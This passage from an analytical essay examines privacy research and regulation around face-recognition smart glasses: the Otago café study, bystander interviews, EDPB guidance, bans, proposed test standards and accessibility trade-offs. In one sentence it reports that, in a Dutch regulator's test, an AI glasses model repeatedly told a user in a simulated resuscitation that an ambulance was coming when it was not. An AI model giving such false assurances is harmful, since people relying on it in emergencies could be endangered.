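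For the second visit, participants came in groups of six, two in each of three roles. The roles are based on the way face search engines charge for full access.

| Role | Wore glasses in the café | Could read about others | What others could read about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid user | Yes | Web information about everyone registered, and what paid users had written about themselves | Their own description, plus web information for other paid users |
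| Free user | Yes | Paid users' own descriptions, and web information about free users | Web information |
| Non-user | No | Nothing | Web information, for paid users only |

After the researchers explained these rules, the group spent three minutes in a study room, where everyone wore glasses that displayed only names. Perera and colleagues call this equal exchange the Kantian condition, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules that could apply to everyone.

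Next, the six went down to a café that was open to the public and had ten minutes to find a partner for a pub quiz, which was a pretext for talking to people. Between two and four actors posed as customers who also wanted quiz partners. They pretended not to know about the glasses, although they had tried them on. Each actor had a $10 voucher to buy a wearer a coffee, which would bring the wearer face to face with the staff. Nine of the café's ten employees had agreed to register their faces, either with their real details or with fictional ones that ChatGPT had written.

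The glasses, a model called Frame, sent pictures through a phone to a server, which did all the recognition. The server computed an embedding of 128 numbers for the face, compared it with the registered embeddings and sent back the text. This took three seconds at first, and the researchers later cut it to 1.8. Afterwards, the six answered a questionnaire and discussed the experience together for 20 to 35 minutes.

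### What the participants described

The unequal access had the most visible effects. One non-user, called Ava in the paper, said wearers approached her with lines like "Oh, you just won this award" but offered nothing about themselves, so she had to ask their names. Another non-user found it hard to make conversation because she had no comparable information about the wearers. Some wearers tried to compensate by volunteering more about themselves or mentioning only part of what they could read. Free users drifted towards other wearers because their glasses displayed nothing about anyone else. When most people came up as "Unknown", one free user reported that his glasses might have frozen.

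Participants were describing things that had happened minutes earlier, so their accounts are better evidence than answers about imaginary scenes. Much of the rest of the interviews was prediction. Some participants thought that people would shun wearers, cover their faces in public or post less online, and one expected the privacy problem to fade once everybody had the glasses. Ten minutes of experience did not test these predictions, though it may have made them better informed.

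Participants also disliked being described by web search results, because these could be old or wrong. They wanted to write their own descriptions but didn't trust others to write honest ones. Some saw no difference between using the glasses and looking someone up online. Most saw a difference, because a person who takes out a phone has chosen to search, and the other person may notice and object. They accepted only narrow uses, such as remembering the names of people they had already met, or networking at a conference where everyone had agreed to it.

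The researchers were sensible not to count how many people held each view, because six people who have just listened to each other do not give six independent opinions.

Perera and colleagues are similarly cautious about the questionnaire, which had 12 items on a six-point scale. Responses differed significantly between the study room and the café (*p* = 0.0001), but the effect was small, at 0.38 standard deviations. Responses did not differ significantly among the three roles (*p* = 0.665). The researchers had designed the questionnaire to get people thinking before the interview and had not validated it, so they give the numbers "limited significance".

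The second result is also hard to rely on because the café session differed from the first in length, location, number of people and information on display, and it always came second. Any of these could have affected the scores. The lack of a difference between roles is more interesting, because non-users clearly described their disadvantage. The groups may have been too small, or the questions too blunt, to detect one. But paid users were uneasy too, and one said that knowing about someone who knew nothing about him "just gets really creepy really quickly". Perhaps everyone disliked the arrangement about equally, for different reasons.

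### What the move from the laboratory changed

The team had studied the same subject indoors. In *Don't look at me like that*, by Perera, Regenbrecht and colleagues, 50 participants talked to three partners in turn, for three or four minutes each, to pick someone to go to a pub quiz with. Everyone wore Snap's Spectacles. The software could detect a face but not recognise it, and didn't need to, because the researchers knew who would sit opposite whom and had entered the text about each person in advance. Participants had supplied all of that information themselves.

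Many of the opinions were the same in the laboratory and the café. Participants in both places complained of a power imbalance, distinguished a deliberate search from information that simply appears, and made an exception for conferences. A study meant only to collect views on face recognition would have gained little from moving to the café.

Participants in the café could choose whom to approach, whereas those in the laboratory sat opposite an assigned partner and couldn't drift towards other people with glasses or walk up to a stranger who had none. The free users' preference for fellow wearers and Ava's encounters both required a room with several people, some of them without glasses. In the laboratory, some participants hadn't noticed that their partner could read more than they could. The researchers suspected that people felt safe because they were in an experiment and had written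 the information themselves.

However, the team also introduced working recognition, web information, the three roles and different glasses between the two studies, so the location cannot be credited with the whole change. The dark lenses of the Spectacles had hidden people's eyes and made emotions hard to read, whereas Frame has clear lenses. Giving glasses to only some participants may have mattered more than the café, and the researchers could have done that in the laboratory. To isolate the café's effect, they would have to run the same roles with the same glasses in both places.

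### What stayed staged

Everyone the glasses could name had agreed to be named. About 17 people in the café knew that a study was under way: six participants, about four actors, about three employees and four researchers helping to run the session. Of the 54 participants, 45 were university students, and the average age was 25. Only the 20 paid users could read about people who weren't wearing glasses, and they wore their glasses in the café for a combined 200 minutes.

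The pub quiz also made strangers approach each other far more often than they would over an ordinary coffee. This was useful for a ten-minute session, but the study can't show how often a wearer would use such information without the quiz.

The recognition task was easy because the server searched a small gallery and had been trained on hundreds of pictures of each participant's face. Perera and colleagues report how long recognition took but not how often it gave the right name, so their study adds little evidence about how well glasses can identify a stranger.

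The researchers had gathered the information by hand rather than having the system search the web in the café, and they told participants so by email afterwards. Participants seemed to believe that the search was live, though the researchers concede that the filming on the first visit may have revealed that it wasn't. They also suggest that a live search could have reduced the delay, but this seems unlikely because a chain of live searches like I-XRAY's takes longer than fetching a prepared sentence.

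The researchers used PimEyes, a face search engine, only for participants and not for staff. A paid user who read about the employee making the coffee therefore saw details that the employee had supplied or that ChatGPT had invented.

### What it takes to display "Unknown"

The other customers had not registered, so the glasses displayed "Unknown" for them, but the system still processed their faces. Before the glasses could display "Unknown" for a man at the next table, the camera had to photograph him, the phone had to send the picture to the server, and the server had to find his face, turn it into an embedding, compare it with those of registered people and find no match. The system had a separate response for pictures in which it found no face, so "Unknown" meant that it had found a face and completed the search.

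Perera and colleagues write that the prepared database spared members of the public who had not consented from "scanning". It did spare the man a web search, since nobody uploaded his picture to PimEyes, but the system still processed his face exactly as it would a participant's until the comparison failed. The paper does not say whether the server kept the pictures or embeddings of people it could not match. This matters more to a bystander than the word on the display, because a system can keep the faces it fails to match, as NameTag's code did by saving them to a folder.

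The "Unknown" label also covered people whom the system had recognised. According to the paper, when a free user looked at an actor, the server identified the actor and looked up the actor's role, then withheld the information because free users were not entitled to it. The free user who thought his glasses had frozen could not have told whether the system had no name for a person or was withholding it.

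An idea that came up in both Otago studies is that glasses should recognise only other people who use the system. Perera and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which people receive as much information as they are willing to share and everyone gives explicit consent. But consent isn't visible, so a camera that relies on faces to establish it has to check everyone's face for a match, including the faces of people who never signed up. A radio tag like the one in BLINDSPOT would avoid this, because the glasses could label only people who carried a tag and ignore other faces. With tags, the glasses would not have needed to scan the other customers' faces in the café, but the researchers would no longer have been studying face recognition.

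According to the paper, EU law allows the use of biometric data to identify someone only with that person's explicit consent, unless an exemption applies. The Otago team worked in New Zealand, but a European team that wanted to repeat the study would first have to ask its lawyers whether it could use bystanders' biometric data.

### The people who matter have not agreed

Ethics committees normally require researchers to get people's consent before studying them, but someone who has read an information sheet and signed a form is no longer a bystander. Committees can make exceptions. American rules, for example, let them waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable, but naming strangers from their faces is hard to describe as a minimal risk.

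Researchers can get round the problem by using actors, which lets them observe what a wearer does on meeting a stranger whose details appear on the lens. But actors can't show what a real stranger would do, because their reactions are performed. Researchers use props for the same reason. *VisGuardian* (2026) presents a tool for hiding private things from the cameras of AR glasses at home. Its evaluation in "real-world scenarios" took place in a decorated home with private items already in place, so that the 24 participants would not have to expose their own. Software may treat a planted letter just like a real one, but participants have no reason to mind if a planted letter leaks.

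Researchers can also film first and ask for permission afterwards. This worked in the webcam experiment by Portnoff and colleagues, but in a café, people leave before anyone can ask them, and those who mind most are the most likely to refuse. Suppose the camera captures 100 customers, 30 of whom object to being filmed. If 20 of the objectors and five of the others refuse permission, the researchers keep 75 people, of whom only ten object. They would report that 13% of customers minded, when the true figure was 30%. Deleting a recording also does not undo the processing already done.

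The request would also have to be quick. Windl, Laboda and Mayer (2025) examined how users could consent to brief, unplanned interactions with AR glasses, which leave no time to read a privacy policy. The experts they interviewed suggested a belt with privacy controls, physical sliders and buttons, a companion device, and icons in the wearer's view. A customer waiting for coffee would have none of this equipment, so a researcher would have to ask for consent in person.

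The Otago researchers could deceive participants and explain afterwards because they had their email addresses. In a public place, nobody has the other customers' addresses, and identifying them to apologise for filming them would itself invade their privacy. A notice by the exit would reach some of them. Even with willing participants, researchers should check whether the deception succeeded. Before revealing the truth, the Otago team could have asked each participant to guess which customers were actors, which would have been a better measure than the impression that people were convinced.

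### A camera that did not work

The remaining option is to observe real bystanders without recording them. Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno (2014), in *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses*, did this in eight Seattle cafés in the spring and summer of 2013. One researcher sat down to work wearing video glasses with a non-working camera attached. A second researcher, already seated, later approached other customers for an interview and took notes by hand. Over 12 sessions of 20 to 90 minutes, they interviewed 31 people, and only four declined.

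The researchers first asked people whether they had noticed the glasses, and 11 of the 31 had not paid them any particular attention. The share among all the cafés' customers was probably higher, because the researchers approached people who had reacted to the device or were likely to have noticed it, and left alone anyone absorbed in a laptop or a conversation. The device was also much more conspicuous than the glasses now on sale.

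Sixteen people were indifferent to being around such a device, 12 were negative and one was positive, with six people expressing more than one of these reactions. Seventeen wanted the wearer to ask before recording, seven did not or didn't care, and the answers of the other seven were missing or unclear. Twelve were interested in a device that would block recording and six were not, but there was no usable answer from the other 13. Interviews with strangers in cafés get cut short, which is one drawback of this method.

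The method reached people whom a university study would be unlikely to recruit. Nearly half were 35 or older. A foster parent worried that footage might identify the children in her care, and a woman in social services worried about victims of domestic violence whose former partners were looking for them. The Otago students also feared that people could misuse the information, but these two participants knew particular people who could be harmed.

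Denning and colleagues decided not to record the interviews either, partly so that people who dislike being recorded would talk to them. Their notes are less complete than transcripts. Because the camera captured nothing, the study measured reactions to the idea of a camera and could not test whether a protection would have hidden anyone. The researchers anticipated the difficulty with "Unknown", warning that a system which recognises everybody in order to blur those who have opted out may leak as much as it protects.

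Singhal, Neustaedter and colleagues (2016), in *You are Being Watched*, also interviewed bystanders on the spot, and covered phones and live streaming as well as glasses. In 2013, eight of the people in Seattle said bystanders would not expect glasses to record because the devices were so rare. That reason is becoming weaker now that millions of pairs have been sold.

### What everyday wearers report

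Wearers can take real cameras into far more places than a research team can. For *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues had 15 people keep a diary for 14 days about wearing Ray-Ban Stories, the predecessor of Ray-Ban Meta, and then interviewed them. Six already used the glasses and nine were new to them.

The wearers thought the recording light was ineffective and that the design hid the technology from people who didn't know about it. They felt that the burden of protecting bystanders fell on them, and found this emotionally taxing. They also wanted a signal obvious enough to tell others about a recording but discreet enough not to draw attention to the wearer, which is hard to achieve. Wang and colleagues found the same conflict when they interviewed 20 people, half researchers and half experienced users, about twelve kinds of protection. Signals that informed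 bystanders also disrupted the occasion. But the interviewees rated the protections without using them in the street.

New wearers in the diary study thought critically about the glasses, while existing users did not scrutinise them in the same way. Existing users may have grown used to the glasses, or people with strong doubts may never buy them or may stop wearing them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because two weeks is too short to see whether new wearers' attitudes change with long-term use. Keeping a diary about privacy may also make people think about it more.

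The information about bystanders comes only from what wearers wrote and said about them. If a woman on a bus saw the light but said nothing, the wearer had no reaction to report.

| Study | What the camera did | Bystanders | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perera and colleagues, laboratory | Detected faces | None, since everyone took part and wore glasses | Three talks of 3–4 minutes |
| Perera and colleagues, café | Named people who had registered | Non-users, actors and staff had agreed; the researchers did not interview other customers | 10 minutes |
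| Denning and colleagues | Nothing | Customers who agreed to an interview after seeing the device | 20–90 minutes |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Took photos and videos | Known only through the wearers | 14 days |

None of these studies combined working recognition with interviews of strangers who had not known about it.

### Has anyone tried a protection for longer?

There seems to be no published long-term field trial of software that hides bystanders. Gao and colleagues used "bystander privacy" and "consent" among their search terms to assemble 163 papers on smart glasses, and they list adaptation to everyday use as a direction for future research. David-John, Ji and Selinger (2024), two of whom helped to design BystandAR, address the subject in *Understanding the long-term impact and perceptions of privacy-enhancing technologies for bystander obscuration*, a position paper that sets out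 a vision rather than reporting a trial. Among the systems described earlier, I-Pic probably came closest to such a trial, with 15 volunteers and three days of photographs.

The diarists wore glasses with a recording light for two weeks, which is longer than any software protection has been tried. They judged the light a failure, but nobody asked the bystanders it was supposed to warn.

A long trial of blurring would raise the consent problem in a new form. Suppose that 20 wearers use the software for two hours a day over four weeks, and each passes 30 people an hour. If it leaves a face visible in 1% of those 33,600 encounters, there will be 336 exposed faces. Someone would have to search the video for them to count the failures, so the researchers would end up with a collection of images of the strangers whom the software had failed to protect.

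They could instead have a program on the glasses count the visible faces and then delete the video. But faces that one detector misses, such as small or half-hidden ones, tend to be hard for others to detect too. If the checking program found only 30% of the exposed faces, it would count about 100 failures instead of 336, and the protection would appear to fail less than a third as often as it did.

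Researchers could answer some questions without strangers, in an office where everybody has agreed to take part. They could find out whether wearers leave the protection switched on after the first week, whether the battery lasts until the evening, and whether colleagues still raise a palm after a month. They could also test the prediction that people will stop minding the glasses. Denning and colleagues point out that views of a technology change with repeated exposure and when people start to use it themselves. A ten-minute session can't detect such changes. But an office study couldn't show whether strangers would learn the gesture, because somebody will have taught it to everyone there.

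## What would a standard test still leave undecided?

Regulators have asked for better warnings without waiting for long field trials. On October 13, 2026, the EDPB adopted a statement on smart glasses calling for recording signals that are hard to disable and encouraging the industry to write standards. A standard test could show whether a pair of glasses meets a requirement, but somebody would still have to set that requirement, including how many exposed faces are too many and whether strangers should have to ask before the glasses hide their faces.

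### What European regulators ask for

The EDPB calls its text preliminary, and Rijo (2026) notes in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that it binds no company and names no manufacturer. The text applies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The controller can be the wearer, the manufacturer, the company that runs the AI, or several of them jointly.

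Suppose the woman in the café films her lunch and sends the video only to her sister. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it doesn't apply to her, though criminal law still might. If she posts the video on a public account, she becomes a controller and has to inform the people in it. If she asks the AI about the tree outside, the company that analyses the picture can be a controller for the data of the people sitting under the tree, even though she is exempt. The EDPB says such a company should not rely on wearers to inform people on its behalf. By that reasoning, Google can't meet its own duties just by making wearers promise to ask permission.

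In passages quoted by SmarterArticles, the EDPB says companies would find it difficult to get valid consent from strangers, and it rules out asking after the recording. A company could instead claim a "legitimate interest", which requires weighing its purpose against the interests of the people affected, but the EDPB expects this claim to be particularly difficult to justify for AI training.

Its suggested warnings include lights visible in many lighting conditions, shutter sounds, spoken commands, alerts on the phones of people who have signed up for them, and frames that look less like ordinary glasses. These measures should be "impossible or difficult to disable", as far as current technology allows, and the glasses should not record when something covers the light. According to a footnote, people can mistake a white LED for a reflection of the sun.

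A laboratory can't yet test most of what the EDPB asks for, because the EDPB gives no numbers. "Many lighting conditions" could mean an office and a cloudy street, or also include a beach at noon. A testable version might require that, at three metres, 80% of people who don't know about the glasses notice the light within five seconds, but someone would still have to choose the 80% threshold.

Some authorities doubt that a light could ever be enough. In the G7 compendium of June 2026, CNIL reports that regulators have questioned recording lights because nobody has comprehensively tested them in the field. Luxembourg's data protection authority holds that an indicator light alone doesn't satisfy the duty to inform people, partly because it doesn't always show every function in use. A perfect visibility score would not resolve that objection. The compendium also mentions that the Berlin Group,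 an international working group on data protection, suggested that very small devices broadcast a signal, and that Canada's privacy commissioner advises consumers to prefer cameras with a physical cover. A bystander could learn more from a closed cover on glasses than from an unlit LED.

### From advice to bans

Many institutions have decided not to rely on the light. The compendium mentions bans in Philadelphia's courts and restrictions in exam rooms. Salmon Byrne (2026), of the business ethics company Ethisphere, adds that the US Air Force has barred personnel in uniform from wearing glasses that can record. According to The Next Web, American cinemas, schools and federal agencies have banned Meta's glasses, and China's military keeps smart glasses out of its facilities.

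These bans don't depend on people noticing the light, but somebody at the door has to recognise the glasses. In a study by HateAid, reported by Soares, 65% of adults could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones, and 61% did not correctly recognise the LED as a recording signal. HateAid is campaigning against the glasses, so an independent repeat would be useful.

The Dutch data protection authority went further on November 19, advising consumers not to buy AI camera glasses. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) says the advice concerns general use, so it presumably allows for people with a particular need. The authority tested six models on sale in the Netherlands. In a simulated resuscitation, one pair repeatedly told the user that an ambulance was coming when it wasn't, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van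 AI-camerabrillen* (2026). The authority did not name the models, because it had tested only a sample. This avoids singling out the manufacturers whose products it happened to pick, but owners can't tell whether theirs is the pair that failed.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom thought the advice was too weak and complained in *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026) that the regulator was leaving "peeping glasses" on the market despite the safety risks. A week later, the Consumentenbond and other Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses, order changes to existing pairs and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by December 24.

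In Germany, Hamburg's parliament has called for smart glasses to be banned on public transport and in swimming pools, and the federation of consumer organisations is suing Ray-Ban, saying buyers did not learn that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. European consumer groups have also protested jointly in BEUC's *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*. Five countries, including France and Germany, want a common EU position. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, agrees that safeguards are necessary but has expressed confidence in the existing rules.

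The United States has no national rule requiring smart glasses to have a recording light, according to Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights*. A Pennsylvania bill would ban the sale of glasses without one and forbid recording people without their specific permission (SlashGear, *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light*, 2026). The bill was still waiting for a committee in June. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a narrower bill that would have penalised people for using smart glasses to record others without permission in places generally considered private (LAist, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, 2026). Newsom found the bill's language overbroad, according to Holt's *Newsom vetoes smart glasses privacy bill* (2026).

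The German law firm Noerr argues against broad bans in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. Regulators read the household exemption narrowly because of a 2014 judgment by the EU's highest court about a Czech homeowner whose fixed camera continuously filmed the pavement outside his house. Noerr says glasses are different because people carry them around and film only occasionally. It thinks the purpose of a recording matters more than the place, so a holiday video should be as lawful with glasses as with a phone. It accepts that voyeuristic filming, targeted recording of individuals and indiscriminate filming outside ordinary social settings are unacceptable with any device.

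That is a reasonable case for leaving tourists alone. It is less convincing about strangers, because Noerr wants the law to consider what society accepts, and people disagree about whether society accepts these glasses. Noerr also compares the debate to the one over Google Street View, when Germans got unusually broad rights to have their homes blurred. Hamburg's authority has since ended the automatic blurring of buildings, but Google still blurs faces on Street View in every country, so the precedent shows at most that Germany overreacted about houses. Noerr contrasts German calls for bans with milder guidance from Sweden, France, Austria and Latvia, and notes that Street View met hardly any objections in the Netherlands. Since the Dutch authority's advice in November, Germany looks less like an exception.

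### Has anyone begun to write a standard?

China has probably come closest to a standard test. According to Gizmodo, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has issued a code of conduct that aims to standardise recording lights and urges manufacturers to get explicit consent from the people recorded. Flanders-China's *China issues industry code of conduct for smart glasses* reports that the code also asks companies to process data on the device where possible and to find and patch software flaws. The code is industry guidance, not a test with a pass mark. China also has a new national standard that covers smart glasses, but CGTN (2026) describes it as a way to grade how intelligent AI devices are, which doesn't measure how well they protect bystanders.

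No standard for testing bystander protection seems to have appeared yet, though a committee could be working on one that it hasn't announced. International bodies are working on related subjects. BSI's draft *BS IEC 63145-50 Eyewear display* (2026) covers how users interact with displays in glasses, and ISO/IEC's *Bare-face representation of XR glasses wearers for communication* (2026) covers avatars that show a wearer's face without the headset.

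Standards for testing biometric systems would only partly cover bystander protections. The ISO/IEC 19795 series defines error rates such as false matches, and distinguishes between tests on stored images, tests with volunteers in a simulated setting and tests in the place where people use the system. One part covers differences between demographic groups. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers attempts to fool a sensor, for example with a mask. A laboratory could use these methods to measure how well software names people in video from glasses. But the methods count a failure to recognise a face as an error, even though it protects a bystander, and neither series includes a test of whether anyone notices an LED.

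Manufacturers want to help write the rules. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, EssilorLuxottica says it is working with authorities to "safeguard privacy and set new industry standards". Leaving the company out would be unwise because it knows the hardware better than any regulator, but the fact that it sells the product is a good reason for others to set the pass mark.

### What a minimum test report would contain

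Reports of the tests described so far often left out details that readers needed to compare or repeat the tests. A short standard form could prevent most of these omissions.

| Item | What testers would report |
|---|---|
| Product | Model, firmware and app versions, test date and all privacy settings |
| Scenes | Distances, angles, light in lux, walking speeds and number of people, and whether the scene was live or a replay |
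| Sample | Number of different wearers, bystanders and places, as well as the number of clips |
| Unit | Encounters in which at least one frame identifies the bystander, with the recognition software and gallery used |
| Errors | Bystanders exposed and subjects wrongly hidden, as counts for each group of people |
| Warning | Share of uninformed people who noticed it, and who understood it, with the light on and off |
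| Path of the image | Every app, device or server that receives an uncovered copy |

For example, testers might report that six of 400 bystanders (1.5%) were identifiable at least once, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 3.2% if the encounters were independent. If four of those six were among the 50 participants with the darkest skin, the rate would be 8% for that group and 0.6% for everyone else. The interval for the group of 50 would run from about 2% to 19%, so the testers would need more people to say how large the problem was.

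The form would also need to list the people and conditions the testers left out. If they tested no children, a school could not use the result. A staged café would still differ from a real one, but the form would let readers see by how much.

### How many failures are too many?

None of the regulators has proposed a maximum failure rate. Even a low rate could expose many people. By the lower of the earlier estimates, wearers of the glasses Meta shipped in 2025 would have 70 million encounters a day. If they recorded during one encounter in a hundred, a protection that failed 1% of the time would expose 7,000 people a day, and one that failed 0.1% of the time would expose 700. Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements, but someone would still have to decide whether exposing 700 people a day is acceptable.

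A stricter setting also has drawbacks for wearers. Of the two sets of gaze thresholds tested for BystandAR, the stricter one exposed 0.68% of bystanders' faces instead of 1.86%, but hid 6.37% of subjects' faces instead of 3.73%. With equal numbers of bystanders and subjects, it wrongly hides about 2.2 extra subjects' faces for each extra bystander's face it protects, so it is better only if exposing a bystander is more than 2.2 times as bad as hiding a subject. Corbett and colleagues recommended the looser setting as the better balance, which implies that they judged exposure to be less bad than that, at least for equal numbers. With three bystanders for every subject, the break-even point falls to about 0.75, so the stricter setting is better even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

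Engineers can calculate these ratios, but they have no special authority to decide how much a stranger's exposure matters. The stranger is the person most affected and usually isn't consulted. A regulator could ask bystanders as well as wearers before setting the number.

A regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to the average failure rate or to each group's rate. The imaginary product above would meet a 2% limit on average while failing much more often for one group. Requiring it to meet the limit for every group would be fairer but would take a much larger test. By the earlier calculation, a 1% limit requires about 300 encounters without a failure, so testing five groups separately would require at least 1,500. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 470 per group. A regulator that can't run a test that large could accept a looser limit for each group or test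 fewer groups, but it should make that choice public.

### Should strangers have to ask?

Software can hide everyone unless they agree to appear, or show everyone unless they object. The best evidence on what people want comes from O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*. They asked 102 people about 11 things that AR glasses might do, from using the camera to identifying people or estimating their emotions. For each one, participants chose between four rules:

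- The headset may include me without asking.
- It may include me, but I can withdraw.
- It must leave me out, but may ask me.
- It must leave me out.

Respondents answered separately for a close friend, a friend, a familiar stranger, a stranger, and a stranger with accessibility needs. The paper calls the first two rules "opt-in" and the last two "opt-out", the reverse of how most people use the words.

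What the headset was doing and who was wearing it both made a significant difference to what people wanted. More than 80% wanted a stranger's headset to leave them out by default if it was making a 3D copy of them, inferring their emotions or measuring signs such as their pulse. But more than half would let any wearer's headset include them by default if it was only removing or muting things in the wearer's view, and close to 70% would let a friend's headset do so to alter how they looked to the friend. For most activities, over 60% chose one of the two middle rules, which let people change the default.

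O'Hagan and colleagues recruited mainly through AR and virtual reality groups, and 80% of participants were under 35, so they were not typical bystanders. Participants also only imagined the activities, so they could demand consent without having to answer a request every few minutes. The paper also contradicts itself on relationships. In one passage, the wish to be left out increases with the strength of the relationship, while in another it is strongest with strangers. The percentages fit the second. The first passage is also the only one that gives the direction in which a wearer's accessibility needs shifted the answers, so it's safest to conclude only that those needs had an effect.

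If people outside the sample would answer similarly, no single default will suit everyone. The software would need information about what an app is doing with the picture and how the wearer knows each person. An operating system could require apps to declare their purpose. Determining the wearer's relationship to each person is harder, because recognising a friend by face means checking strangers' faces too. Typically, more than 70% of participants liked the idea of a headset that applies preferences they have given in advance, but somebody would have to store those preferences and match them to the right person.

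Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that bystanders can't effectively opt out when they first have to learn about the recording and then approach the wearer. The earlier calculation, in which a gesture system hid only about 20% of bystanders, supports her. Field studies could measure the actual share, and how often hiding people by default spoils a video of friends. They couldn't settle the legal question of what to assume about someone who has expressed no preference. Under the GDPR, silence doesn't count as consent, but a company can sometimes rely on another legal basis, such as legitimate interest, which is central to the dispute over AI training.

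A bystander's wish to be informed can also conflict with other people's privacy. For several of the more intrusive activities, nearly half of participants wanted to know fully and in real time what a stranger's headset was doing if they had not consented. The researchers illustrated this with a floating video feed of the headset's activity, which in a café could show every customer to every other customer.

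### What if the wearer switches it off?

Laboratories usually test a protection while it is switched on, but wearers may turn it off. Suppose it hides 99% of bystanders when it is on, and wearers leave it on in 95% of encounters. The glasses would then expose about 6% of bystanders rather than 1%. A woman whom a man wants to film secretly faces a higher risk than that average, because he is more likely than most wearers to have turned the protection off.

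Some people will pay for ways around the recording light. TechNode (2026) reports that Chinese online shops had sold more than 5,000 stickers designed to cover recording lights. SmarterArticles recounts that a hobbyist in the United States charged $60 to disable the light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, before Meta announced its countermeasures. Neither figure measures how often people filmed secretly afterwards, and some buyers may just have disliked the light. A test report could state how much time, money and skill each known method takes. A protection that takes an hour of soldering to defeat is much better than one that a cheap sticker can defeat, though still not perfect.

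A protection that wearers can switch off may still be useful against people other than the wearer. Google's planned redaction, if it works, would protect bystanders from the company's AI but not from a wearer who uploads an ordinary video to a face search engine. The test report should therefore list each route that an image with uncovered faces can take, because a single privacy score would not show which routes the protection blocks.

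How far to restrict owners is a public decision. Jakub Zientala, a public affairs consultant quoted by Carey, would require better safeguards, such as glasses that stop recording if the light is covered, damaged or no longer works, before considering a blanket ban. Pennsylvania's bill would also outlaw devices that stop the light from working. Stronger measures, such as blocking all software the manufacturer has not approved, would make tampering harder but also stop owners and outside researchers from examining the glasses. Testers can estimate how much protection such a block adds, but their tests can't settle whether that protection justifies giving Meta or Google more control over a product someone has bought.

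### Who tests the next version?

An update can invalidate a test result within weeks, as happened with the Hamburg examination. If six models each received an update every two months, a laboratory that retested after every update would need 36 rounds of testing a year, or 108 working days at three days each. Short checks after minor updates would reduce the work, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor. The manufacturer knows most about what has changed, but it also has an interest in classifying updates as minor.

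Access is a harder problem than time, as the Hamburg authority found with the glasses' encrypted traffic. A manufacturer could give testers a test mode that shows exactly which images leave the glasses, without handing over its encryption keys. But glasses in test mode might behave differently from those in the shops. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Testers should also buy ordinary pairs anonymously and check that they behave the same way.

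Research could show how often updates change the results and whether manufacturers' own tests agree with independent ones. If they nearly always agree, a regulator might accept the manufacturer's tests and repeat a random sample. Only a law or a binding agreement can determine who pays, what access a company must give, and whether it has to stop sales when an update fails. The Dutch groups have also asked the court to order changes to glasses that people already own, so judges may have to rule on those glasses before any standard covers them.

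### When a blind wearer needs the camera

The EDPB recognises disability aid as one use of the glasses, and Virkkunen says benefits to disabled people don't exempt the devices from EU law. Neither position settles what should happen when a blind wearer needs a picture that includes someone who doesn't want to be in it.

An experiment could show how often blind users' needs conflict with bystanders' privacy. Blind participants could use the glasses for everyday tasks with face hiding on and off. Reading a menu or finding a door should work equally well either way. Finding an empty seat requires detecting people but not showing their faces. Recognising a friend across the room requires a face, though the friend could register in advance. If most tasks work with strangers' faces hidden, the law would have to resolve far fewer conflicts than the general argument suggests.

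A standard test would still leave undecided when a user's accessibility needs should outweigh a bystander's objection. A blind woman who hears someone approaching at night may want to know whether he is smiling or looks angry. To tell her, the glasses have to analyse his face without his consent, and he may object even if they delete the picture immediately. Three participants in the survey by O'Hagan and colleagues commented that their information should be available to people with accessibility needs, but they can't consent for other bystanders. The Hamburg authority would decide such cases individually. This is fair in principle, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer in two seconds, so lawmakers would have to write at least a rough general rule.

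One option is to let visually impaired people use live descriptions that store nothing, while keeping the ordinary rules for saved video. That would require a way to establish who qualifies. Asking for medical proof would make disabled people disclose private information to a technology company. Letting anyone switch on an accessibility mode would give covert filmers an easy excuse, unless the mode could not save or share anything, which a laboratory could check.

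Rules written for other wearers can also hurt blind ones. If the camera must shut down whenever the recording light fails, a blind man could lose the AI's descriptions of his surroundings halfway through a journey. The ban Hamburg has proposed for public transport could take them away where he needs them, unless it makes an exception. SlashGear describes the exceptions in the Pennsylvania bill as very limited. If a court treated a question to the AI as a recording under that bill, he might need permission from everyone in front of him before asking what was there.
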